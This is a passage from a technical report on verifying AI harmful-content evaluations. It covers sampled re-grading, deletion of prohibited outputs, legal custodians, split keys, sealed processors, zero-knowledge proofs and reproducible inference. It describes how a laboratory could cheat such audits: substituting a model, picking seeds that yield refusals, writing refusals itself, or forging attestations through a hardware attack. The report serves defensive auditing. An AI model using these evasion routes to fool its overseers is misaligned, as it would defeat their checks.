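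A different approach is to keep the share of unsafe outputs that nobody reads below a chosen limit. *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* (2026) tries to do this by using an imperfect automatic grader to decide which outputs people should read. On one benchmark of 7,040 outputs, the methods it tested came close to the limit. On a smaller one, two of them slightly exceeded it. Humans had judged 30% of the outputs in the larger set and 21% in the smaller one to be failures. If only 1% or 2% were failures, there would be far fewer examples from which to set the review threshold, so the limit would be harder to guarantee.

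### When the sample has to grow

An auditor who finds more errors than expected will want to sample more outputs. But an ordinary margin of error is valid only if the sample size did not depend on the results. An auditor who keeps sampling until the figures look acceptable will eventually get acceptable figures by luck.

*Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) recommends using a confidence sequence, which is a margin of error that stays valid however often the auditor checks the results and whenever they stop. This margin is wider than an ordinary one for the same number of outputs. The paper does not test its full procedure on real evaluations with live graders. Because error rates borrowed from another model are unreliable, the auditor should also draw a separate random sample for each model.

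Random selection protects the audit even when the automatic graders are bad. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) combines automatic grades with human checks of randomly selected items. In its experiments, the method's margins of error stayed valid when the graders were biased, when their errors were strongly correlated, and when they all failed together on about 8% of the items. Worse graders only increase the number of human labels the method needs for a precise answer. People checked 5% to 15% of the items in these experiments, which took 500 to 1,500 labels.

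### What to keep after the audit

The sample that the auditor re-graded is the natural one to keep, because the public seed shows that nobody selected it to flatter the laboratory. It would contain 51 flagged and 299 unflagged outputs, or 3.5% of the run. About 26 would be truly prohibited, compared with 112 in the full archive. A later auditor could re-grade the sample under a new definition or with a better method, but the margins of error would be no smaller than before.

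Those 26 outputs may still include complete weapons instructions, so the sample needs the same security as a full archive and its own deletion date. If the law forbids keeping a certain kind of output, as US law does with CSAM, the laboratory cannot keep even a sample of it. The laboratory does not have to be the one that holds a lawful sample.

### Finding every copy

Deleting a file usually removes only the computer's record of where the file is. The contents stay on the disk until new data overwrites them. A nightly backup or cloud snapshot may also contain a copy, a grader's browser may have cached the file, and a reviewer may have taken a screenshot on a phone.

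If another company hosts the model, it may log the prompts and outputs under its own terms. The laboratory cannot erase those logs, so it should agree on a retention period with the company in writing before the run. Even then, a court can order the company to keep them longer, as happened to OpenAI in 2025.

Preventing copies is far easier than finding them. The laboratory can run the test on machines excluded from backups and cut off from the internet, and have reviewers read outputs on a locked-down screen in the same room. Before sending the first prompt, it should also list every system that will handle an output, so that it later knows where to look for copies.

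### Overwriting the data or destroying the key

The standard US guidance on erasing storage is *Guidelines for Media Sanitization* (Chandramouli and Hibbard, 2025), or NIST SP 800-88. The standards agency NIST published the current revision in September 2025, replacing a version from 2014. The public draft from that July describes three levels of erasure. "Clear" protects against attempts to recover data through the device's ordinary interface. "Purge" makes recovery infeasible even for an advanced laboratory but may leave the device usable. "Destroy" gives the same protection and ruins the device.

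Overwriting replaces the old data with something harmless. It can work well on a magnetic hard drive, but most modern computers use flash storage. Flash storage spreads data across spare cells that ordinary write commands cannot reach. Chandramouli and Hibbard give the example of a drive with 1,024 gigabytes of physical storage, of which the user can reach 900. Overwriting all 900 could leave old outputs in the other 124. Some drives have a built-in command that erases every area, but the user has to trust that the manufacturer implemented it properly.

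The alternative is to encrypt each output before storing it and later destroy the key, which Chandramouli and Hibbard call cryptographic erase. The encrypted data remains, but nobody can read it without breaking the encryption. Destroying a key takes a fraction of a second and also makes any encrypted backups unreadable. For cloud storage, it may be the only practical way to purge data, since the customer has no access to the physical disks. Technical guidance on the cloud is still incomplete. *Storage Security Shake Up*, a presentation from the storage industry association SNIA, lists a standard on erasing cloud and virtual storage among those under development.

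Cryptographic erase fails if anyone stored the data unencrypted first, or if a copy of the key survives. Chandramouli and Hibbard advise against trusting it if the keys have been backed up or lodged with a third party, unless the organisation is highly confident about where those keys are. According to NIST's announcement, the final *Guidelines for Media Sanitization* (2025) clarifies when keys managed outside the device may be acceptable. Destroying the key also doesn't remove screenshots or other copies of the decrypted output.

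Encryption suits sampling because the laboratory can give each output its own key. Ten thousand 32-byte keys take up only 320,000 bytes. Once the auditor has drawn 350 outputs and released the rest, the laboratory destroys the other 9,650 keys. Chandramouli and Hibbard prefer erasing a whole device to erasing part of it, because it is hard to verify that no data spilled into another area. A cautious laboratory could therefore copy the 350 outputs to a new encrypted drive, check them against their hashes, and then destroy the old drive and all the old keys.

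None of this makes illegal images lawful to store in the meantime, because section 1466A still covers an encrypted image while the key exists.

### What a deletion certificate shows

After erasing a device, the person responsible can fill in a certificate. Chandramouli and Hibbard list what it should record, including the device's manufacturer, model and serial number, the method and tool used, how someone verified the result, the verifier's name and signature, and the date and location of the verification. Their list treats the location of any backups as optional, but a laboratory deleting harmful outputs should always record it.

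A certificate can be accurate even when the erasure failed. Chandramouli and Hibbard therefore separate verification, which checks that the procedure finished properly, from validation, which checks whether the procedure could remove the data. In their example, a technician uses a strong magnet to erase a flash drive. The magnet may work perfectly, but flash memory does not store data magnetically, so the data is likely to survive.

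Chandramouli and Hibbard warn that if an organisation has lost track of its devices, its certificates will show that it erased certain ones but not whether it erased them all. For an AI test, the certificate should therefore also account for the outputs. It would give the published root and show how many of the 10,000 rows the laboratory deleted, kept or had to hand to the authorities. An auditor can check that these figures add up to 10,000 and that the row numbers of the retained outputs match the draw.

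A certificate cannot prove that no other copies exist. Copying a file leaves the original unchanged, and the copy may be on a device missing from the laboratory's records, where an auditor would not know to search. Access logs, disabled USB ports and a witness from outside the testing team make a secret copy less likely but cannot rule one out. The laboratory should say that it destroyed every copy it knew of, and list the systems it searched.

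## Let an outside auditor check without handing over copies

An auditor who re-grades the 350 sampled outputs has to read them, but does not need to take copies. The auditor can read them on site under supervision, although somebody still has to store them. Alternatively, the laboratory and the auditor can run the test inside a sealed area of a processor that neither can look into, and release only the result. This can work without storing any outputs, although in one recent trial the auditor did receive them.

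### Who can hold what the laboratory cannot

A custodian is a body legally permitted to hold material that others may not. Mithani describes NCMEC, which runs the CyberTipline, as the only group the US government has authorised to handle CSAM. Police and prosecutors also hold it as evidence. The REPORT Act gave some legal protection to companies that store and transfer the material for NCMEC, according to *Blackburn, Klobuchar Bill to Strengthen Investigation of Child Exploitation Passes Senate*, from Senator Blackburn's office.

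In the United Kingdom, the Internet Watch Foundation, a charity, assesses reported images of child sexual abuse and works to get them taken offline. British law has a defence for people who handle such images to prevent, detect or investigate crime. Checking a company's violation rate does not fit that defence well, so the Foundation would probably need authorisation under the new testing power before it could audit a test.

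Auditing AI tests is not the main job of any of these bodies. NCMEC, for example, passes reports to police and helps identify victims, so a request to re-grade 50 synthetic images would compete for staff time with reports about real children.

Relying on a custodian also takes time. Thorn's engineers have to wait for partners to review a model's mistakes, and one of them, David Rust-Smith, told Mithani that this "limits the velocity" of the work. The article does not give the length of the waits, but they probably matter less to an auditor, who may need one round of answers where a developer needs dozens.

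An auditor could save the custodian's time by sending another grader and getting back a list of labels, much as the Gaussian probing team ran its tests through the bodies that held the CSAM adaptors. The custodian's staff would then need to look at only the images on which the two graders disagreed, and a few others as a check.

For weapons instructions, the obvious custodians are government laboratories, such as Los Alamos and Lawrence Livermore in the United States and the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory at Porton Down in the United Kingdom. They have secure storage, security-cleared staff, and specialists who can judge whether a procedure would work, which most auditors cannot do. The US agency responsible for nuclear weapons has already tested Anthropic's models in a classified setting. But a government may classify what its specialists find. The public would then get a verdict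 without the evidence, and would have to trust a body that may have its own interest in the result.

### Inspection without copying

American criminal courts face a similar problem when prosecutors charge someone with possessing CSAM. The defence has to examine the evidence, but each new copy could spread. Congress addressed this in 2006 with 18 U.S.C. § 3509(m), which requires the material to stay in the "care, custody, and control" of the government or the court.

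Under this rule, a court must refuse a defendant's request for a copy so long as the government makes the material reasonably available. To do that, the government must give the defendant, the defendant's lawyer and any expert who might testify for the defence "ample opportunity for inspection, viewing, and examination" at one of its own facilities. The court in *United States v. Johnson* said the rule's purpose was to prevent unauthorised release and redistribution. A Fifth Circuit opinion published by FindLaw also cites the interests of the child victims, who are not parties to the case.

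The government can withhold copies only if it provides real access. In 2007 a federal judge in Virginia ordered prosecutors to hand over a copy because the defence's experts could not reasonably do their work at a government facility.

An audit agreement could use the same bargain. The outputs stay where they are, and the auditor may bring an expert they choose. Everyone wants to avoid copying, so the agreement needs a different penalty for inadequate access. The auditor could treat any output that the host fails to show properly as missing, and count it against the laboratory.

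Reading 350 outputs at two minutes each takes just under 12 hours, so two people working separately could finish in two days. The auditor should check each output against its hash before labelling it, and should supply the program for this check, because the host could write one that always reports a match.

The Illinois audit law does not guarantee that the auditor can take any evidence away, so the agreement should. It should let the auditor keep the row numbers, the new labels and the answers to a fixed list of questions. None of these contains the text of an output.

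Section 3509(m) applies only to criminal proceedings and gives an AI auditor no right to view anything. A laboratory can still adopt the arrangement by contract for weapons instructions and other material it can lawfully hold. For CSAM, both the host and the auditor would need legal authority first.

### The Safe Cloud Storage Act

The newest American law on custodians, the Safe Cloud Storage Act, helps police rather than testers. It protects companies that store CSAM for law enforcement agencies and prosecutors from most lawsuits and criminal charges over that work. President Trump signed it on December 2, 2026, according to the White House's *Congressional Bills H.R. 2302, H.R. 2400, H.R. 5254, H.R. 7834* (2026). In *Rep. Laurel Lee’s Safe Cloud Storage Act Advances* (2026), Lee's office presents it as a way to help investigators modernise how they handle digital evidence.

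The House Judiciary Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 7834* (2026), the version before the committee in July, sets these conditions for a storage company:

- It may open the material only with the agency's consent, and only for maintenance, technical help or running forensic tools.
- It must keep the number of employees with access to a minimum and list those who have had it.
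- It must use end-to-end encryption or an equivalent, and pay for an independent security audit every year.
- It must keep the material in the United States unless the agency needs to send it abroad for an investigation.

The committee's version also covers what happens if an agency stops paying or ends the contract without arranging a lawful transfer. The company must then alert the authorities and keep the evidence safe until another agency can take it. An agreement to store test outputs needs a similar clause, since a laboratory or an auditor can go out of business.

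A company loses its protection if it is negligent, reckless or malicious, or acts for an unrelated purpose. Bureaucracy Times' *The Safe Cloud Storage Act's “Approved Vendors” Are Approved by Nobody* (2026) points out that a company becomes an "approved vendor" through a contract and a notification letter, without any government certification. The committee's version lets the company send that letter to the Justice Department up to 30 days after signing the contract.

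The law covers some AI-generated images. Bureaucracy Times reports that it extends to obscene drawings and cartoons under section 1466A, and to fake intimate images of identifiable children. The last category first appeared in the *Safe Cloud Storage Act*, a companion bill that the U.S. Senate passed in May.

None of this protects a laboratory, because it is not storing evidence for the police. If a laboratory reported an illegal output, the police could keep the image with a protected company, but an auditor would have no right to see it there. The committee's version lets an agency share material with others "as necessary for an investigation or prosecution", which does not cover checking a violation rate. Congress could reuse the conditions in a safe harbor for testing, requiring the same encryption, access lists and yearly audits of anyone who stored test outputs.

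### Splitting the key

A laboratory can encrypt a lawful sample and split the key so that no single person or organisation can decrypt the sample. The simplest method uses a random number r as long as the key k. One party gets r and the other gets k ⊕ r, where ⊕ compares two numbers bit by bit and gives 1 where they differ and 0 where they match. Each share on its own looks random. Combining them recovers the key, since (k ⊕ r) ⊕ r = k.

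This method fails if either party loses its share. The cryptographer Adi Shamir published a more forgiving one in 1979. To let any two of three parties recover the key, the laboratory picks a random number a and computes points on a straight line:

f(x) = k + ax (mod p)

Here p is a large prime number, and "mod p" means keeping only the remainder after dividing by p. The three parties receive f(1), f(2) and f(3). With k = 42, a = 17 and p = 97, their shares are 59, 76 and 93. The first and third parties can work out that the line rises by (93 − 59) / 2 = 17 at each step, so the key is 59 − 17 = 42. One party alone learns nothing about the key, because a line through its single point could start at any value of k. Real keys are far longer, but the calculation is the same.

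The laboratory, the auditor and an independent body could each hold one share. A thief would have to steal two shares as well as the encrypted file. The laboratory could not reopen the sample by itself, and the audit could go ahead even if one party refused to cooperate. When the retention period ends, any two parties can make the file permanently unreadable by destroying their shares, because the remaining share cannot open it alone.

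Even with a split key, the laboratory could have kept another copy of the outputs, because it held them before encrypting them. Anyone who sees the key when two parties combine their shares can also copy it, so the parties should combine them only on an isolated machine in the reading room and then encrypt the sample with a new key. Splitting the key also does not make it lawful to store CSAM, because the parties can still decrypt it.

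### How a sealed processor proves what it ran

A trusted execution environment, or secure enclave, is a sealed area of a processor. It runs a program that the processor's operator cannot read or alter, and it can prove which program ran. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) explains how this works.

The manufacturer burns secret numbers into each processor, which uses them to derive a signing key. The manufacturer also publishes a certificate for that key, so anyone can check that a signature came from a genuine chip. A separate, temporary key encrypts everything the sealed area holds in memory. For a harmful-content evaluation, the procedure would be as follows:

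1. The laboratory or a cloud company starts the sealed area. The system hashes each layer of software as it loads, from the lowest-level code up to the test program. These hashes form the measurement.
2. The sealed area creates a new pair of keys. Anyone can use the public key to encrypt data for it, but the private key never leaves.
3. The auditor sends a random number. The processor signs a report containing the measurement, the public key and that number. This signed report is the attestation.
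4. The auditor checks that the signature is genuine, that the measurement matches the software both sides agreed to, and that the random number is the right one. An old report would contain a different number.
5. The laboratory encrypts the model's weights and sends them in. The auditor does the same with the prompts and the grader.
6. The program generates and grades the outputs, releases only what both sides agreed to release, and shuts down. The processor then destroys the temporary key, leaving the contents of the memory unreadable.

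A matching measurement is reassuring only if the auditor knows what the software does. Ideally the software is public and always compiles to exactly the same file, so anyone can rebuild it and confirm that it gives the expected measurement. The auditor also has to check that the software has no way to send data out. Trask and colleagues give the example of remote login, which, if left on, lets an administrator change the program after the processor has signed the report.

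Companies may want to hide parts of their code, which makes that check harder. *Double Blind Evals* proposes letting each side black out sensitive parts, provided that the hidden code uses only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data over a network. The auditor can then be fairly confident that the hidden code does not leak the prompts, without seeing how the model works.

This would solve several problems that hashes alone cannot. The signed result can include a hash of the weights, so the laboratory cannot quietly test a different model. It also cannot invent the labels or drop flagged prompts. It would struggle to repeat the test in secret and report the lowest rate, because only the auditor has the prompts. However, the software must prevent the laboratory from replaying the auditor's encrypted files.

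No exception in the American statutes clearly covers an image that exists only briefly in encrypted memory, so a laboratory could not run a sealed test for CSAM without legal risk.

### Attestable Audits

In *Attestable Audits* (2025), Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues built a working prototype of such a test at the University of Cambridge. They ran a small version of Meta's Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters) in a sealed area of an Amazon cloud server. They sent it 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks, covering general knowledge, summarising text and toxic language.

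In their design, the sealed area releases one aggregated result. It also signs a statement that ties this result to hashes of the model, the test program and the test data, and publishes the statement in a public log. Nobody sees the outputs, and they disappear when the sealed area shuts down because it has no permanent storage.

The design also lets a company run its public service after release in another sealed area, which starts only if the model's hash matches the one in the log. A user can then confirm that the model answering a question is the one that was tested, which an archive of outputs could not show.

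The prototype was slow because its sealed area had no graphics processor:

| | Sealed area | Ordinary graphics processor |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 202 |
| Cost per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $0.12 |
| Toxic outputs | 2.4% | 2.6% |
| Correct answers on general knowledge | 51.4% | 58.9% |

A token is a short piece of text, often part of a word. By these figures, the sealed area was about 110 times slower and 48 times more expensive than the graphics processor. The introduction to *Attestable Audits* gives the cost as 21.7 times that of the graphics processor, but that figure matches an ordinary processor without a sealed area. Schnabl and colleagues expect sealed graphics processors could reduce the extra cost to about five times.

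If the 10,000 outputs in the invented example averaged 300 tokens each, the prototype would take about 19 days to generate them, compared with four hours on the graphics processor. The run would cost about $174 instead of $3.60, so the delay is a bigger obstacle than the price. The laboratory could shorten the delay by running several machines at once.

Memory was a more serious constraint. To fit the model into the sealed area, the researchers had to store its weights less precisely, which probably explains much of the drop in general knowledge. The difference in toxic outputs is one output in 500 and could easily be chance. The sealed area can certify that the reduced model came from the original, but not that the two behave alike. An auditor who tests the reduced version should say so in the result.

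### The trial on Gemini

Trask and colleagues used newer hardware to test a commercial model, Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. Their main partner was AVERI, a research institute that evaluates AI systems. The prompts came from AILuminate, a safety benchmark made by the industry consortium MLCommons. They covered weapons, cyberattacks, hate speech, self-harm and violent crime, and no model had processed them before.

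The main aim was to protect the prompts and the model, not to contain the outputs. If Google saw the prompts, they could end up in a later model's training data, which would make the benchmark useless. Google also did not want to give anyone the model's weights. Each side therefore sent its secret into a sealed area on a Google cloud server with an NVIDIA H100 graphics processor. A 2024 trial with the UK's AI Security Institute and Anthropic had already tested the method on GPT-2, an old and very small model, using five rows of test data.

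In the general description of the method, only aggregate figures leave the sealed area. In this trial, however, AVERI decrypted the outputs, some of which may have been hazardous, and its staff graded them. Trask and colleagues do not report whether AVERI kept the outputs or what violation rate it found. If AVERI deleted the outputs, nobody, including Google, can now check its labels.

The account gives much less detail about the other trial. Singapore's AI safety institute tested the same model with private prompts designed to elicit content that would be harmful in Singapore. The account does not say who graded the outputs, whether anyone stored them or what left the sealed area.

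Trask and colleagues don't report the total cost or how long the test took. They say the method adds less than 5% to the computing work, but they take that figure from NVIDIA and did not measure it in the trial. They consider people's time the main obstacle now, because both sides have to negotiate legal agreements and review each other's code.

AVERI also had to trust Google more than the method intends. Google could not easily rebuild the model's software from public components, so AVERI knowingly accepted some hidden code that was not on the approved list. Google's services also signed and verified the attestation, and outsiders could not fully reproduce the operating system.

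*Double Blind Evals* argues that a cloud company could cheat only by conspiring with the chip manufacturer. That is less reassuring when the cloud company has a stake in the result, and in this case Google owned the model, ran the server and checked the attestation. The argument also depends on nobody being able to extract secrets from the hardware. In October 2025, researchers published TEE.fail, an attack that used equipment costing less than $1,000 to read data passing between a server's processor and its memory. They recovered keys that let them forge attestations. The attack requires physical access to the machine, which the company running the server has.

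A test could use two kinds of sealed hardware made by different companies, so that a forger would have to break both. But Schnabl and colleagues warn that a flaw in either one could leak the model or the prompts.

A harmful-content evaluation could go further than either project by running the grader inside the sealed area and releasing a sample as well as the counts. The grader would publish the root of the run record, then choose a random sample, encrypt it with a split key and discard everything else. The laboratory would never see the sample in readable form, but an auditor could re-grade it later with another key holder's consent.

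### Proving a label without showing the output

A zero-knowledge proof lets one party convince another that a statement is true without revealing anything else. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) describes how such proofs work in audits of AI models. The party making the proof first publishes commitments, values that fix a hidden file so that nobody can swap it later. The salted hashes in the run record already serve as commitments to the outputs.

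Suppose row 4,217 contains the hash h and the label "prohibited". The laboratory has also published a commitment to its grader, G. It can then prove that it knows a salt and an output for which both of these are true:

H(salt, output) = h and G(output) = "prohibited"

The auditor learns that the committed grader gave this label to the output behind the hash, but learns nothing more about the text. If the laboratory does this for all 10,000 rows, it can show that the grader flagged exactly 200 of them and that nobody typed in the labels by hand.

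The laboratory has to make the proof while it still has the output. It can then delete the output and keep the proof, which anyone can check years later.

These proofs don't show where the outputs came from. A dishonest laboratory could write 10,000 mild texts, grade them and prove every label. To rule this out, a laboratory would need another, usually larger, proof that the committed model produced each output from the stated prompt.

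These proofs also take a lot of computation, because the laboratory has to turn every step of the grader's calculation into algebra and prove each one correct. Bicakci (2026), in *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model*, says they take too much computation to be practical for language models with tens of billions of parameters. They may be practical for smaller graders. In 2024, a system called zkLLM took just under 15 minutes to prove one pass through a model with 13 billion parameters, and a grader needs about one pass to return a one-word label. At that speed, a single machine would take about 104 days to prove all 10,000 outputs, but less than four days to prove the 350 in the sample. Newer systems may be faster.

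### What the auditor still has to trust

| Arrangement | Who reads the outputs | Does anyone store them? | What the auditor has to trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised reading | The auditor | Yes, the laboratory or a custodian | The host's security and cooperation |
| Re-grading by a custodian | The custodian | Yes, the custodian | The custodian's honesty and skill |
| Split key | Nobody, until enough key holders agree | Yes, in encrypted form | That key holders will not conspire and nobody kept another copy |
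| *Attestable Audits* | Nobody | No | Amazon's hardware, the software and the grader |
| *Double Blind Evals*, AVERI trial | AVERI's staff | Not reported | Google, including code that AVERI could not inspect, and the chip manufacturers |
| Zero-knowledge proof | Nobody outside the laboratory | Not after the proof is complete | The cryptography, the grader and the source of the outputs |

Supervised reading requires the least trust in technology and lets the auditor disagree with a label directly, but it exposes more people to the material. A zero-knowledge proof, or a sealed test that releases only totals, avoids this extra exposure, but the auditor then has to accept the grader's labels.

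A certificate is only as reliable as its assumptions. Luck and colleagues show that a model can pass a cryptographically sound audit on a fixed set of test data and still behave differently on new data. An auditor should therefore use prompts the company has not seen, and keep them secret until the company has committed to a model.

Running a test faithfully also does not correct a poor grader's errors. In Bicakci's words, "Remote attestation does not certify that the model made a good decision." At the error rates assumed in the invented example, a sealed test would report a violation rate of 2% when the true rate was 1.1%, and the signature would prove only that nobody had tampered with the 2% figure.

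People still have to re-grade a random sample from the same run to correct that figure. The sealed area could release the sample's unflagged outputs to the auditor, since nearly all are harmless, and send the flagged ones to a supervised reading room.

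## Repeat the test instead of storing its outputs

A laboratory has less reason to store an output it can reproduce on demand. It keeps the model, the prompts, the settings and the random seed, deletes the outputs, and regenerates one only when somebody needs to check it. In the invented example, an auditor who doubted row 4,217 would ask the laboratory to run that row's prompt again. If hashing the new text with the stored salt gave the published hash, the auditor would have the original output and could grade it.

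This works only if the same inputs always produce the same text, and on ordinary servers they often don't. When the text differs, the auditor can still repeat the whole test and compare the two violation rates, which checks the overall rate but not the individual labels. Either kind of repeat produces prohibited material again.

### Why the same settings give different text

A language model generates text one token at a time. At each step it computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and the software picks a token based on those scores. At a setting called temperature zero, the software always picks the token with the highest score. At higher temperatures it picks partly at random, but a fixed seed makes the random numbers the same each time. In theory, both methods are repeatable.

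In practice the scores vary slightly because computers round. A processor stores a limited number of digits for each value, so the result of a long sum depends on the order of the additions. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* gives an extreme example. Adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, because rounding removes the 0.1. Subtracting 10²⁰ from 10²⁰ first and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1.

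Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, argues that repeating a test can give different outputs mainly because other people are using the same server. Engineers often attribute the differences to the many cores of a graphics processor, which may finish their work in a different order each time. The company doubts that this is the main cause because a processor that repeats the same matrix multiplication on the same data gets identical results.

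A server processes requests in batches, and the batch size affects how it divides up each sum. *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang et al., 2026) illustrates this with a sum of four numbers. With one request, the processor splits the sum between two of its units and computes (a + b) + (c + d). With four requests, each unit handles whole sums and adds a, b, c and d in order. The totals can differ in their last digits. A tester using a commercial server cannot see how many other requests were in the batch, let alone recreate it.

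Most of these differences have no effect. But when two tokens have nearly equal scores, a rounding error can change which one is higher, and the model then continues from different text. *BlockLock* (Qi, Reviriego and colleagues, 2026) traced one such case to the 280th step of an answer, where a score of 24.625 became 24.5 and the top two tokens changed places. The model was handling one request at a time, so batching is not the only cause. Switching off one of NVIDIA's standard software routines stopped the variation.

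### A thousand answers to one question

In September 2025, Thinking Machines Lab gave Qwen3-235B, a large open-weight model, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero, generating 1,000 tokens each time. The model produced 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

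Changing one token changes the hash, so an auditor who compared hashes would reject most of these answers. Two answers drawn at random from the 1,000 would match at most 7.8% of the time, because the most common text made up only 7.8% of them. The auditor could not tell from the hash whether a mismatch came from a harmless rounding error or from a different model. Short refusals would probably match more often than the long, compliant answers an auditor most wants to check, because they have fewer tokens at which to diverge.

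Thinking Machines Lab fixed the problem by rewriting three of the model's basic operations so that each adds numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. All 1,000 answers were then identical. In a separate speed test on a smaller model, 1,000 answers of about 100 tokens took 26 seconds with the ordinary software, 55 seconds with the first version of the fix, and 42 seconds with an improved version.

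Estimates of the slowdown vary widely. *CoRun* reports that rewritten operations of this kind can reduce the work a server completes by up to 74%. Zhao and colleagues instead process each prompt separately and then pad the batch to a fixed size. This was 15% to 324% faster than the rewritten operations, and it also works with seeded random sampling. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) reports a slowdown of about 34% for SGLang, a widely used server program. Qi and colleagues fixed the shape of the batch, which added less than 1% to the response time. With ordinary batching, they got the same text in only 52.59% of comparisons.

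These slowdowns matter a lot to a company serving millions of users but very little to a tester. Even with a 74% loss of speed, the four-hour run estimated earlier for 10,000 outputs would take about 15 hours.

### Check repeatability before deleting anything

A "deterministic" setting in the software does not guarantee identical text. *Vosti* (Qin, Du and colleagues, 2026) defines inference as deterministic only if the same model, configuration, prompt and starting random state produce scores that are identical to the last bit at each position. The paper tests the deterministic modes of SGLang and another popular server program, vLLM. On Llama 3.1 8B, vLLM's mode passed every comparison, but on Gemma 3 4B, both programs' modes failed some comparisons of every kind. For instance, when the batch changed, one version of vLLM's mode gave identical scores in only 193 of 296 cases.

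A tiny difference in scores often leaves the text unchanged, so these figures overstate how often a hash would fail to match. Qin and colleagues also built a server program and proved mathematically that its main parts meet their definition. The program passed all 5,488 comparisons on seven models.

A laboratory can measure how often regenerated outputs fail to match the originals on its own system. Before deleting anything, it regenerates 299 randomly chosen outputs while the server is under a different load, and compares their hashes with the recorded ones. If all of them match, the laboratory can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of the outputs would fail to match under similar conditions. It should publish the result with the run record so that auditors can judge how much weight to give a later mismatch.

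Those conditions include the hardware. Zhao and colleagues do not promise identical text if the type of processor, the software version, the number format or the way the model is split across processors changes. vLLM's *batch invariance* page lists the NVIDIA, AMD and Intel processors that support the mode, but an auditor may not be able to find the same processor in five years.

Some methods give identical results on different machines. *Verde* (2025) describes a software library that performs the operations in the same order on any hardware, which added about 60% to the running time of a small Llama model. *Deterministic, Reproducible Inference in Exact Integer Arithmetic* (2026) uses whole numbers, which need no rounding when added, and reports identical results on two families of processor. If the laboratory has to convert a model to whole numbers, it should do so before the test, because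 otherwise the auditor would be repeating the test on a slightly different model.

### Checks that allow for rounding errors

An auditor can check whether a text plausibly came from a given model without requiring a rerun to produce identical text. The auditor runs the prompt and the finished output through a trusted copy of the model in a single pass and compares the internal values with those from the original run. The single pass is much faster than generating the text again. Small differences are acceptable, but large ones suggest a different model or configuration.

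*TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) records the 128 largest activations in the model's last layer once every 32 tokens. It uses the largest because rounding errors affect them least. Each compressed record is 258 bytes. The check fails if more than 38 of the 128 recomputed values differ substantially in size from the recorded ones, or if the smaller differences are too large on average. In the experiments, the check accepted every honest output, even when the checker used a different type of processor, and rejected every output from a different model or an altered prompt. It is less reliable at detecting slight fine-tuning or 8-bit arithmetic, which companies use to save money.

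TOPLOC shows that a text is consistent with a model, but not that the model generated it. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) points out that a dishonest company could write any text, feed it through the correct model and obtain a perfect record. A laboratory could therefore pass a harmful-content evaluation by writing 10,000 polite refusals itself and feeding them through the model.

Token-DiFR, one of the two methods in *DiFR*, largely prevents this by using the random seed. The original software adds a random number to each token's score, scaled by the temperature T, and picks the highest total. The checker repeats the calculation with the same seed and measures how far the recorded token falls short of the one the checker would have picked:

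δ = (ℓ[best] + T·g[best]) − (ℓ[recorded] + T·g[recorded])

Here ℓ is a token's score and g is its random number. If the two tokens are the same, δ is zero. The checker averages δ over many tokens and compares the result with the average from honest runs. In those runs, 95% to almost 100% of tokens matched exactly, depending on the model and hardware.

After 300 tokens, Token-DiFR could distinguish the correct model from a version compressed to 4 bits with an AUROC above 0.999. Subtler changes usually took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens. With false alarms limited to 1% and mixed hardware, the standard version of Token-DiFR failed to detect a small rise in sampling temperature in one of the three models, even after 10,000 tokens. Using the same hardware for both runs solved this problem.

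The seeds for a safety test should be drawn from a public random source after the laboratory has committed to its model and prompts. If the laboratory chose the seeds itself, then at a temperature above zero it could try several for each prompt and record only one that led to a refusal, and every token would still pass the check.

*IMMACULATE* (Guo, Qu and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for customers who cannot see the model. An auditor poses as an ordinary user and sends requests. With each answer, the company sends a hash that commits it to the scores behind that answer. The auditor then reveals who they are, and the company must prove how far those scores were from those of the full-precision model it claims to run. The company produces this proof in sealed hardware to keep the model secret.

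Each check is weak, but the auditor can make many of them. Suppose the company cheats on 10% of requests and each check catches a cheat 1% of the time. One check then has a 0.1% chance of exposing the company, but about 3,000 checks have a 95% chance, by the earlier sampling formula. In the experiments, a single check caught between 1.3% and 10.3% of answers computed with 8-bit arithmetic, and between 42% and 99% of answers from a smaller substitute model. Guo and colleagues used a statistical model to estimate that the false-alarm rate is below one in 100,000, because they ran only a few thousand requests and saw no false alarms.

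| | TOPLOC | Token-DiFR | IMMACULATE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost while generating | 8 bytes and 0.26 milliseconds per token | None | About 1 kilobyte per token and up to 1% of the server's speed |
| Cost of checking | 81 milliseconds in the published comparison | One pass through the model | 400 to 900 times as long as generating the answer |
| Prompts used in experiments | Ordinary chat | Ordinary chat | Mathematics and general knowledge |

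None of the three papers tested its method on a harmful-content evaluation. The methods would probably work on harmful text, because the arithmetic is the same whatever the subject. Very short refusals would each provide little evidence, so an auditor would have to combine many of them.

*IMMACULATE* also looks only for companies that save money by running a cheaper model. It excludes companies that pay more to run a different one, but a company that wanted a low violation rate might do this by testing a larger and better-behaved model than the one it sells.

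These methods are also of little use once the outputs are gone. TOPLOC and Token-DiFR both need the text. IMMACULATE's log of scores can be used to reconstruct each token the model chose, so a laboratory that deleted the outputs but kept the log would still have them in another form. The auditor should therefore run these checks before the deletion date. A program can run them on the laboratory's own machine without anyone reading the text. Unlike a hash, the checks can show which model produced an output.

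### Comparing two violation rates

If nobody can regenerate the original outputs, an auditor can repeat the test and compare the rates. As calculated earlier, chance alone gives the laboratory's 2% a 95% interval of about 1.7% to 2.3%. Suppose the auditor's run gives 240 flags, a rate of 2.4%. That is outside the interval, but it doesn't follow that the two runs disagree, because the auditor's figure is uncertain too. The standard test combines the runs to get a shared rate p, and divides the difference between the two rates by its standard error:

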